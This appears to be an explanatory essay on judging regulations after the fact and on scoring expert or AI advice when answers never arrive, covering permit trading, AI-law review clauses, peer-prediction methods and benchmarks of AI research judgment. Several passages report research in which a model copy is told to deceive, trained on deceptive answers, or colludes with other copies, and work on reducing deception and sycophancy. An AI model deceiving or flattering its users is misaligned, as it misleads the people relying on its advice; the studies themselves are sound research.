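Unregulated firms can be a poor comparison if they compete with the regulated ones. Suppose a rule makes some mills cut production by 10% and their rivals increase theirs by 10%. The gap between the two groups is 20 percentage points, twice the real effect on the regulated mills, and total production hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a comparison group from another industry, but then the two groups are less alike.

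### Sulphur dioxide: one rule, several verdicts

Economists have studied the American programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits more than almost any other environmental rule. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Each year the government gave power stations a limited number of permits, each allowing them to emit one ton of the gas. A station that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't. The programme covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000.

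Supporters of the US sulfur dioxide allowance-trading program often describe it as far cheaper than predicted. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 1990 the EPA expected the program to cost $6.1 billion in the year 2010. In 1998, two research institutes forecast $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion for the same year (all figures are in 2000 dollars). The EPA's forecast was 3.6 to 5.5 times as high as these later forecasts, which were based only partly on what power companies had actually spent.

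Actual spending in 1995 and 1996 was about what the EPA had forecast. Fraas and colleagues report that the programme cost about $700 million to $900 million a year, while the EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion. Morgenstern lists the second phase as having cost more than expected, but he was comparing it with the cheapest possible way of meeting the target, and in 2002 almost a quarter of the generating units studied weren't using their cheapest option. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different years and benchmarks, but quoting only one could make the EPA's analysts look too pessimistic, accurate or too optimistic.

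Much of the saving came from railway deregulation rather than environmental policy. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that Congress's deregulation of the railways in 1976 and 1980 made it much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the east. Some of those stations would have switched to it without any programme. Trading still deserves some credit, because a law requiring every station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke, might have left them no reason to buy cleaner coal.

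The cheaper coal also complicates the estimate of how much pollution the programme prevented. Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 5.7 million. But they generated 25% more electricity from coal in 2004 than in 1990. If emissions had grown at the same rate, they would have reached 19.9 million tons, and the programme would have prevented 9.7 million. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that railway deregulation and other unrelated changes would have removed about two million tons anyway, which leaves 7.7 million. The estimate could therefore be 5.7, 7.7 or 9.7 million tons, depending on what the evaluator thinks would have happened without the programme.

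The forecast of benefits was much less accurate than the forecast of costs. Some studies from around 1990 expected benefits roughly equal to costs. Schmalensee and Stavins quote later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. They conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". More than 95% of the benefit comes from people breathing fewer fine particles, and most of the evidence that these particles are so harmful appeared after the law passed. The lakes and forests that the law was meant to protect have recovered slowly.

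That seems fair, so the result can't show that the officials of 1990 had good judgment. On the evidence they had, the programme was close to break-even. An evaluator who praised their foresight would be making the mistake that Fischhoff's students made about the war in Nepal.

Judging whether trading was a good idea requires a different counterfactual. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues compared the programme in 2002 with a uniform limit that would have produced the same total emissions. Trading was $200 million cheaper and caused $170 million less damage to health. In a 2017 working paper on the same research, they also compared the programme with a scenario in which every station kept its own permits. Relative to that scenario, trading caused $2.4 billion more damage to health, because stations in the west had sold permits to stations in the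 east, where more people live nearby. The first comparison is more useful to a government choosing between trading and a uniform limit, and the second to one deciding whether a ton emitted near a city should require more permits than a ton emitted in a desert.

### Legal duties to look back

Every American president since Jimmy Carter has urged agencies to review their existing rules. Barack Obama issued three executive orders on the subject. Donald Trump's first administration told agencies to remove two rules for every new one, which led them to calculate how much each repeal would save. Those calculations were again forecasts, and the order didn't require anyone to measure what the old rules had achieved. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review, within ten years of adoption, rules that have a large effect on small businesses. A law on evidence-based policymaking that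 took effect in 2019 requires agencies to plan how they will evaluate their programmes, but not to evaluate their regulations. Senators have proposed the SMART Act, which would require agencies to evaluate regulations too.

These duties have produced many reviews but little evidence of what the rules achieved. Resources for the Future's *Looking Back to Assess How Well Environmental Regulations Work* says that few of the reviews agencies carried out over four decades were rigorous enough to show that a rule had caused a result. In these reviews, agencies often look for paperwork to cut or respond to whoever complains most. Academic work isn't always much stronger. Fraas and colleagues counted only five of their 28 studies as having a quasi-experimental design, which looks for something close to a natural control group.

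An agency has little to gain from a rigorous review of its own rules. A review costs money and may show that a rule the agency defended in court had no effect. Independent researchers have therefore done most of the detailed studies, but they depend on data the agency may never have collected.

The European Commission has a similar "evaluate first" principle, under which it should evaluate an existing law before proposing to change it. In Britain, a 2015 act requires ministers to include a review clause in most new regulations affecting business, or explain why they haven't. The first review is due within five years and must assess whether the regulation met its objectives and whether a lighter one could do the same. A department can answer both questions without a comparison group, for example by asking the regulated firms what they think.

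### Rules designed to be evaluated

Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation when the government adopts the rule, because it's often too late afterwards to find out what firms were doing before. Morgenstern suggests that the plan include the outcomes to measure, a comparison group, the data that firms must supply, a calculation of how many firms the study needs, and a completion date.

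Staggered adoption is one way to create the comparison group. Suppose a rule will eventually apply to 200 factories, and a draw decides which 100 must comply two years before the rest. During those two years, average emissions fall from 100 units to 60 in the first group and from 100 to 85 in the second. The estimated effect is

(100 − 60) − (100 − 85) = 25 units

whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the rule with 40.

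The government gives up very little, since every factory has to comply in the end. But the second group knows its turn is coming, so its factories may make some cuts early. If 5 of their 15 units of cuts were made early, the true effect is 30. The comparison also ends once every factory complies, so it can't show effects that take ten years to appear. And politicians may not want to explain to people living near the second group why they have to wait, even though phasing in a rule for practical reasons also makes some people wait.

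A pilot tests the rule in a few places first, which limits the damage if the rule is bad. But places that volunteer may be unusually keen or well run, and firms can move their dirtiest work outside the pilot area. Choosing the places at random from a longer list of volunteers solves the first problem if the results are applied only to similar places, but it doesn't stop firms from moving work.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision but doesn't produce evidence unless the law also requires firms to report data, starting before the rule takes effect. An expiry date can also change what firms do. A filter that costs $10 million and lasts ten years costs $1 million a year under a permanent rule. If the rule might lapse after two years, the filter could cost $5 million for each year it is required, so a firm may choose a cheaper,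 less effective fix. A review of the rule would then underestimate what a permanent rule could achieve.

### Review clauses in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission also has to report on some parts of the law by August 2028, and on the law as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. The rules for high-risk systems hadn't yet taken effect when the Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, so it had no results from them to evaluate.

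Reviewers in 2029 will have trouble finding a comparison group. The Act's different types of obligation take effect at different times, but each starts in every member state at once, so no member state can serve as a control for another. Companies outside Europe are an imperfect substitute, because many sell the same systems in Europe and may follow the Act everywhere. Reviewers should still be able to learn what companies spent on compliance and whether they changed how they test their systems, provided someone recorded what they were doing before.

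They will learn much less about whether a law like this prevents catastrophes. Suppose that without the law there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and that the law may or may not halve it. The chance of getting through five years safely is 95.1% if the law doesn't work and 97.5% if it does. A reviewer who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw five safe years, should now put the chance that the law works at

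0.975 / (0.975 + 0.951) = 50.6%

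## Scoring advice when no answer ever arrives

Five safe years are almost no evidence of whether an AI law works, so a government or funder has to rely largely on advice. An obvious way to judge advice about the distant future is to check how such advice did in the past. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new study of them, but learned very little.

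Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but it's unclear what counts as a city, and the researchers' sources had no figures for exactly 2000.

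Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. This is weak evidence of skill, because the forecaster gave no margin of error and anyone who extended the existing trend might have done as well. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises ever went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

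### Scoring advisers against each other

Economists have devised ways to reward honest advice without waiting for an answer, by comparing advisers with each other. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

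Suppose a foundation asks a large group of experts whether licences for AI developers would make a catastrophe less likely. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47. The other 60% say no, and if the average prediction for no was 75%, it scores ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22. The minority beats the majority. (Prelec uses a geometric average, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

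Honest answers have a higher expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks licences would work has some reason to think others have seen the same evidence, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. This argument assumes that everyone starts with the same background beliefs, that they disagree only because they have seen different things, and that the group is large enough. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train a language model, points out that the size needed depends on those background beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know.

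Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that adviser B will say yes, and raises it to 70% after reading adviser A's report. If B says yes, A scores ln(0.70/0.50) ≈ 0.34. If B says no, A scores ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ −0.51. A random report would leave the observer's estimate at 50%, so A would score zero.

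Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They used four copies of one model, told one copy to deceive, and used a model about sixty times smaller as the observer. They trained the larger model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. It regained most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring never used the correct answers. They also proved that nobody gains by lying when the others are honest and everyone shares the same background beliefs. This is still roughly true when beliefs differ, if the group is large and varied. The proofs don't cover advisers who collude.

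### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict what a group of skilled forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested it on ten questions whose answers would be known in less than four weeks, on topics such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes by predicting the real outcomes, and another by predicting the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The third, a control group, entered a prize draw in which accuracy made no difference.

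| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for predicting outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for predicting the panel | 428 | −0.52 |
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. People who predicted the panel were about as accurate as people who predicted the outcomes, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those who predicted the outcomes did slightly better.

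This is good evidence that predicting experts' answers can motivate people to work out the truth, at least when the experts are good at the subject. Superforecasters had already shown that they could answer short-term questions, but nobody has shown that anyone can judge whether AI licences prevent catastrophes.

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues used the method on questions that would never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. A forecaster asked only how many people will die if the government requires masks may give a high number, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. The teams therefore had to assume that each policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same.

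The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement showed mainly that they thought alike. Their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The ranking could still be right even though the totals were wrong. Later research supported their view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do relatively little, but gave only weak support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

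Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language will do better to ignore it if the other team is likely to miss it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss things. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But for a team of five specialists with the same 10% chance each, it is 59%. This matters a great deal in research funding, where good advisers are often valuable because they see promise in ideas that others have missed.

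### Mistakes that everyone shares

All three methods can reward a mistake if enough advisers make it. Suppose licences would not help, but 90% of advisers say they would because they have all read the same misleading research. If advisers predicted on average that 80% would say yes, the truth serum gives the wrong answer a score of ln(0.90/0.80) ≈ 0.12 and the right answer a score of ln(0.10/0.20) ≈ −0.69. Peer prediction can reward a mistaken yes because it helps an observer who doesn't know the group predict the others' mistaken yeses. Reciprocal scoring rewards an adviser for repeating the panel's mistake.

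Copies of one AI model are the worst case because they share training and can often predict each other's answers. A copy can get an excellent reciprocal score against a panel of copies just by giving its own opinion. If every copy correctly predicts that 90% will say yes, the truth serum scores both answers ln(1) = 0, which doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, three honest copies could expose one that lied, but they couldn't have exposed a false belief shared by all four.

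Consulting models from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation limits the benefit of adding more voters. Rearranged, it shows how many independent advisers a group of N is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

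N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent advisers, and a thousand count as only 1.3. A thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about five.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. If two forecasters answer 50% to every question, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because the errors depend only on the outcomes. Some of the 0.77 may therefore come from questions that were hard to predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It still finds correlated errors, especially among more accurate models and those from the same developer.

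Combining models can still be worthwhile. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market. A weighted combination was more accurate than any single model, and the benefit seemed to come from disagreements among the models. But Douven set the weights using 160 questions that had already resolved, and a funder with only open questions can't do that.

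### Probabilities that contradict each other

Anyone can check whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent without knowing the answers. Suppose an adviser gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and is willing to bet at those odds. A bettor sells the adviser two tickets, one for $0.60 that pays $1 if the claim is true and one for $0.50 that pays $1 if it is false. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so the adviser is certain to lose $0.10.

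The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no set of bets can guarantee an adviser a loss if and only if the adviser's probabilities obey the laws of probability. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to test AI models. A computer looks for the set of bets that guarantees the largest profit against a model's answers. If that profit is zero, no other test of those answers can find an inconsistency. But as Andrews stresses, a consistent model can still have terrible beliefs. An adviser who gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1 is consistent, and so is one who gives them 0.2 and 0.8, but a funder might make opposite decisions depending on which adviser they followed.

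In 2023 Lukas Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the tests to ten rules and compared the results with accuracy on resolved questions. The table gives four of the rules and includes results for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time. A failure is an inconsistency at least as serious as giving 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores.

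| Rule | o1-mini's failures, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

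The last rule looks promising as a guide to accuracy, but the correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with accuracy, at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. All ten consistency checks together correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

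Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but accuracy didn't reliably improve. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. The researchers have published a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually show whether the more consistent models were also better at longer forecasts.

Newer models still give contradictory answers, although *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most do very well on simple consistency checks across the possible outcomes of a single event. Contradictions are more likely when someone asks related questions separately, so a tester should ask each one in a new session. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and then tried several ways of reconciling its answers.

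| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the probabilities to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

Two of the methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions. Without the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Yuan and colleagues had also trained it on questions with known answers, so its success doesn't show that a funder could improve advice by checking consistency alone. A funder can still use the checks to rule out careless advisers or find the parts of an argument that need more work.

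### From questions with answers to questions without

A funder might trust an adviser on open questions because the adviser did well on resolved ones. It is hard to avoid assuming that skill carries over in this way. Even reciprocal scoring relies on that assumption, since superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve.

Some people are much better than others at short-term forecasting. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a four-year tournament of about 500 questions for American intelligence agencies. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project's best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of four rival teams. But Muehlhauser notes that most of the questions looked only one to six months ahead. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' accuracy fell towards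 chance at about five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

Suppose skill on resolved questions and skill on open ones both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Someone one standard deviation above average on resolved questions is then expected to be r standard deviations above average on open ones. If r is 0.5, an adviser in the top 2% on resolved questions (two standard deviations above average) is expected to be one standard deviation above average on open ones, with a 12% chance of being worse than average. If r is 0.2, the expected advantage is only 0.4 standard deviations, and the chance of being worse than average is 34%.

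Estimating this correlation requires resolving some of the hard questions and scoring many advisers. If the true correlation is 0.2 and a funder can score 50 advisers on both kinds of question, the estimate will typically have a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.45. Because that range includes zero, the funder still wouldn't know whether a good record predicts accuracy on the hard questions.

Accuracy on questions that resolve probably correlates at least somewhat with good judgment on questions that never do, because some habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, should help with both. But Muehlhauser lists several ways grantmaking differs from Tetlock's studies. Tetlock chose precise questions with a fixed set of answers, and forecasters could look up how often similar events had occurred. Grantmakers write most of their questions quickly, often about things that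 have never happened, and the factors that matter most to a grant may be impossible to state precisely. It seems reasonable to prefer an adviser with a good forecasting record to an otherwise similar adviser without one, but not to assume that the whole advantage carries over.

Tetlock's earlier study included forecasts of up to 25 years, the last due by 2026. Researchers could narrow the uncertainty a little by checking whether the people who did best on the one- and two-year questions also did best on the longest ones. The result would apply to politics and economics, but perhaps not to AI.

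### Breaking a strategy into steps

An adviser can also split a strategy into steps, some of which will resolve. Suppose a foundation is considering a campaign for AI licences, and two advisers agree on the first three steps:

1. The law passes within three years (20%).
2. If it passes, developers test their models as it requires (70%).
3. If they do, the tests find a dangerous ability before a model's release (50%).
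4. If they find one, the law makes a catastrophe less likely overall.

The chance that the first three all happen is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7%. If one adviser gives the last step 90% and the other gives it 30%, they put the strategy's chance of working in this way at 6.3% and 2.1%. The threefold difference comes entirely from the step that nobody can score. (Funders who use a surrogate index have a similar problem.)

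Even the steps that could resolve often never do. The third question can be answered only if the law passes and developers run the tests, and the chance of both happening is 14%. An adviser would have to forecast 50 such campaigns to get about seven answers to that question. The list may also omit ways the campaign could do good or harm, such as drawing attention to a better law or driving developers abroad.

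Splitting up the strategy is still useful because it shows where the advisers disagree. The foundation can then look for evidence on the fourth step, perhaps from licensing in other dangerous industries, instead of paying for more forecasts about whether the law will pass. It can also choose short-term questions whose answers would change its mind about the final one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict each other's judgments of which questions are informative in this way. That might produce better questions, but the scores would again depend on what forecasters believe about an untested link between the short-term questions and the final one.

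## Testing AI judgment of research and strategy

Researchers have tested AI models' judgment on choices that have a proxy for the right answer, such as experts' opinions, editors' decisions or later citations. Most of these are tests of research taste, the skill of telling which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has done the work. Nobody can yet score a model's advice on whether licences for developers would prevent a catastrophe.

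### Agreement with experienced researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows in an Anthropic programme. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added questions of its own, and the model wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience then scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one.

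At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals that answered the same question, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so the agreement couldn't come from partners persuading each other.

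| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The 68% covers only cases in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct. A short conversation is unlikely to settle the 23% in which the two had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

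For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher had scored higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The result is weaker still because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the highest score would probably have been nearly 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which suggests some real skill, though both results come from the same 92 pairs. A test would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance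 of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs with the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

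The gap between 60% and 77% may also exaggerate how far models are behind. Opus 4.6 helped write and filter the proposals, so it had already removed many that it could recognise as weak. That probably makes the test harder for similar models than judging ordinary applications would be. Unlike the models, the researchers had also talked to a colleague before giving their final scores.

The researchers spent about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more discussing it, while the models typically reasoned for no more than a few thousand words. A funder would spend far longer on a real proposal, and nobody knows whether people or models would gain more from the extra time.

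Newer models haven't closed the gap. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Random guessing would be right about half the time, so unless Astra's score was bad luck, it must have consistently chosen proposals with some quality that the researchers disliked.

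A high score on TASTE would show that a model can predict what a small group of researchers prefer when the choice seems clear to them. That could save a funder a lot of reviewers' time, but it wouldn't show that the researchers' favourites turn out better. If the researchers were right about 80% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%, and a model that scored 95% would be repeating at least three-quarters of their mistakes.

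### What reviewers and editors decided

Conferences and journals have made far more judgments of research than any team could collect. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and selected 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed on whether the work was sound, meaning that the experiments could properly test the claim. An AI model then reduced each paper to a proposal, with the hypothesis and planned experiments but without the results. The benchmark labels 641 of the proposals sound and 458 unsound, based on the reviewers' scores.

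Twelve leading models judged the proposals twice, first with an ordinary instruction and then with a strict instruction to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Instruction | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 58.2% |

The strict instruction made the models much less willing to approve anything, but no better on average at telling the two kinds apart. With the ordinary instruction, a model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 58% to only

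(0.583 × 0.918) / (0.583 × 0.918 + 0.417 × 0.740) = 63%

The strict instruction raised it to 72% but also led the models to reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. Some models changed their answers completely. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate with the ordinary instruction but rejected every proposal with the strict one. A funder who used such a model would need to test the wording of the instructions as carefully as the model itself.

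The conference's reviewers had seen the results, so they might have marked down a good plan because its experiments had disappointing results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

A high score on SoundnessBench would show that a model can catch flaws in an experiment before anyone pays for it. That would be especially valuable if AI agents run thousands of experiments, but a sound experiment can still answer a question that doesn't matter.

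*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) came closer to testing whether models recognise important ideas. The researchers took papers published after June 2025 in eight fields and reduced each one to its research question and theory. Models then had to predict which of four journal tiers had published it, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, the team also tested journal editors and editorial board members.

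| Judge | Correct tier, management |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| 48 editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Their majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on past publications | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The trained models had learned from 4,479 earlier papers labelled with their journal's tier. The most accurate model was small and took about an hour to train on a single chip. The trained models were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. Across the eight fields, they averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of ideas they were most confident about. The editors' confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy.

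These results understate the untrained models' ability. Six of the 11 never used the bottom tier, although a quarter of the papers belonged there. When asked which of two ideas had come from the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 84.3% for a version of the older GPT-4.1 trained on past publications. So the leading models could detect much of the difference between ideas but weren't calibrated to the cutoffs between management journal tiers. The editors hadn't studied thousands of labelled examples either. A fairer test would show the editors and all the models the same examples first.

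A high score here would show that a model has learned what a field's journals prefer. Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 was right 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. This is a bigger concern for a funder looking for neglected ideas, because a model trained on the AI journals of the 1980s might well have learned to rate neural networks poorly. Every paper in the test had also been published, so the results don't show whether the models could identify ideas that deserved publication but never got it.

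*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) dealt with this last problem by including finance papers that hadn't reached a leading journal. A paper whose AI score was one standard deviation above average was 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three journals within two years. Neither the authors' reputations nor the model's memory of the outcomes explained the link. But only 6.5% of the papers appeared in those journals, so a 44% increase brings the chance to about 9.4%. That difference could help an editor sort thousands of submissions but would be of little use to a funder deciding on one project.

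### Citations, awards and unpublished experiments

Other tests use events that happen after a paper appears. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. Models compared summaries of 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, and their choices predicted the ranking poorly. *TastyBench* concludes that leading models "do not have superhuman research taste". That wording is suitably cautious, because no people took the test. With only 38 papers, researchers also can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.32 from zero, so a model with modest skill could have looked as if it had none. But the models did badly even though they came out well after the papers, and their training data may have shown which ones became famous.

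Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, tried to prevent this problem, known as leakage. For most models, they collected papers and publication records from before January 2025 and cut off internet access. The models then made predictions that the team checked in November 2025. One task was to pick which of four papers from the same conference would be cited most. Another was to pick which of four levels of recognition a paper had received, from an ordinary place in the conference's secondary volume to a best-paper award. Letting models search the collected records improved their citation forecasts by about 10 points.

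To check whether the models were relying on memory, Ye and colleagues also asked about awards from before the cut-off. Models that remembered the lists of winners should have done better on the older papers, but seven of the 11 did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 1.5% of the older papers correctly and 23.1% of the newer ones, when guessing would have given about 25%. Ye and colleagues call the difference a strong argument for testing models only on events after their training. The advice is sound, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because the older and newer papers may have had different mixes of awards, or something other than ignorance may have produced such low scores.

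A high score on *Proof of Time* would show that a model can predict which papers attract citations within a few months, since the conferences took place in the spring and summer of 2025. Early citations are a rough guide to later ones, and an even rougher guide to value. Models might also get the right answer by recognising a famous author. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers labelled by citations, offers one way to rule this out. In some of its test pairs, both papers are linked to the same professor, so a model can't use the professor's fame to choose between them.

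*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test that uses 21 unpublished results from biology experiments, supplied by seven academics. A model reads about each experiment and estimates the chance that it will support a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results is an excellent defence against leakage, but with only 21 of them, a model that got 70% right would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

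A high score on Bio-Probe would show that a model can predict the results of experiments, which isn't quite the same as knowing which experiments to run. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 99% probability to a result, the experiment will probably teach researchers very little. They would often learn more from one where the model assigns 50%, provided they care about the answer.

### Choices with measurable results

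AI systems do much better when they can measure whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

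An agent can achieve this without having better taste than the researchers. Suppose that 10% of a researcher's ideas work and there is time to test five of them, while only 2% of an agent's ideas work but it can test 100. The chance of finding at least one that works is

researcher: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%
agent: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

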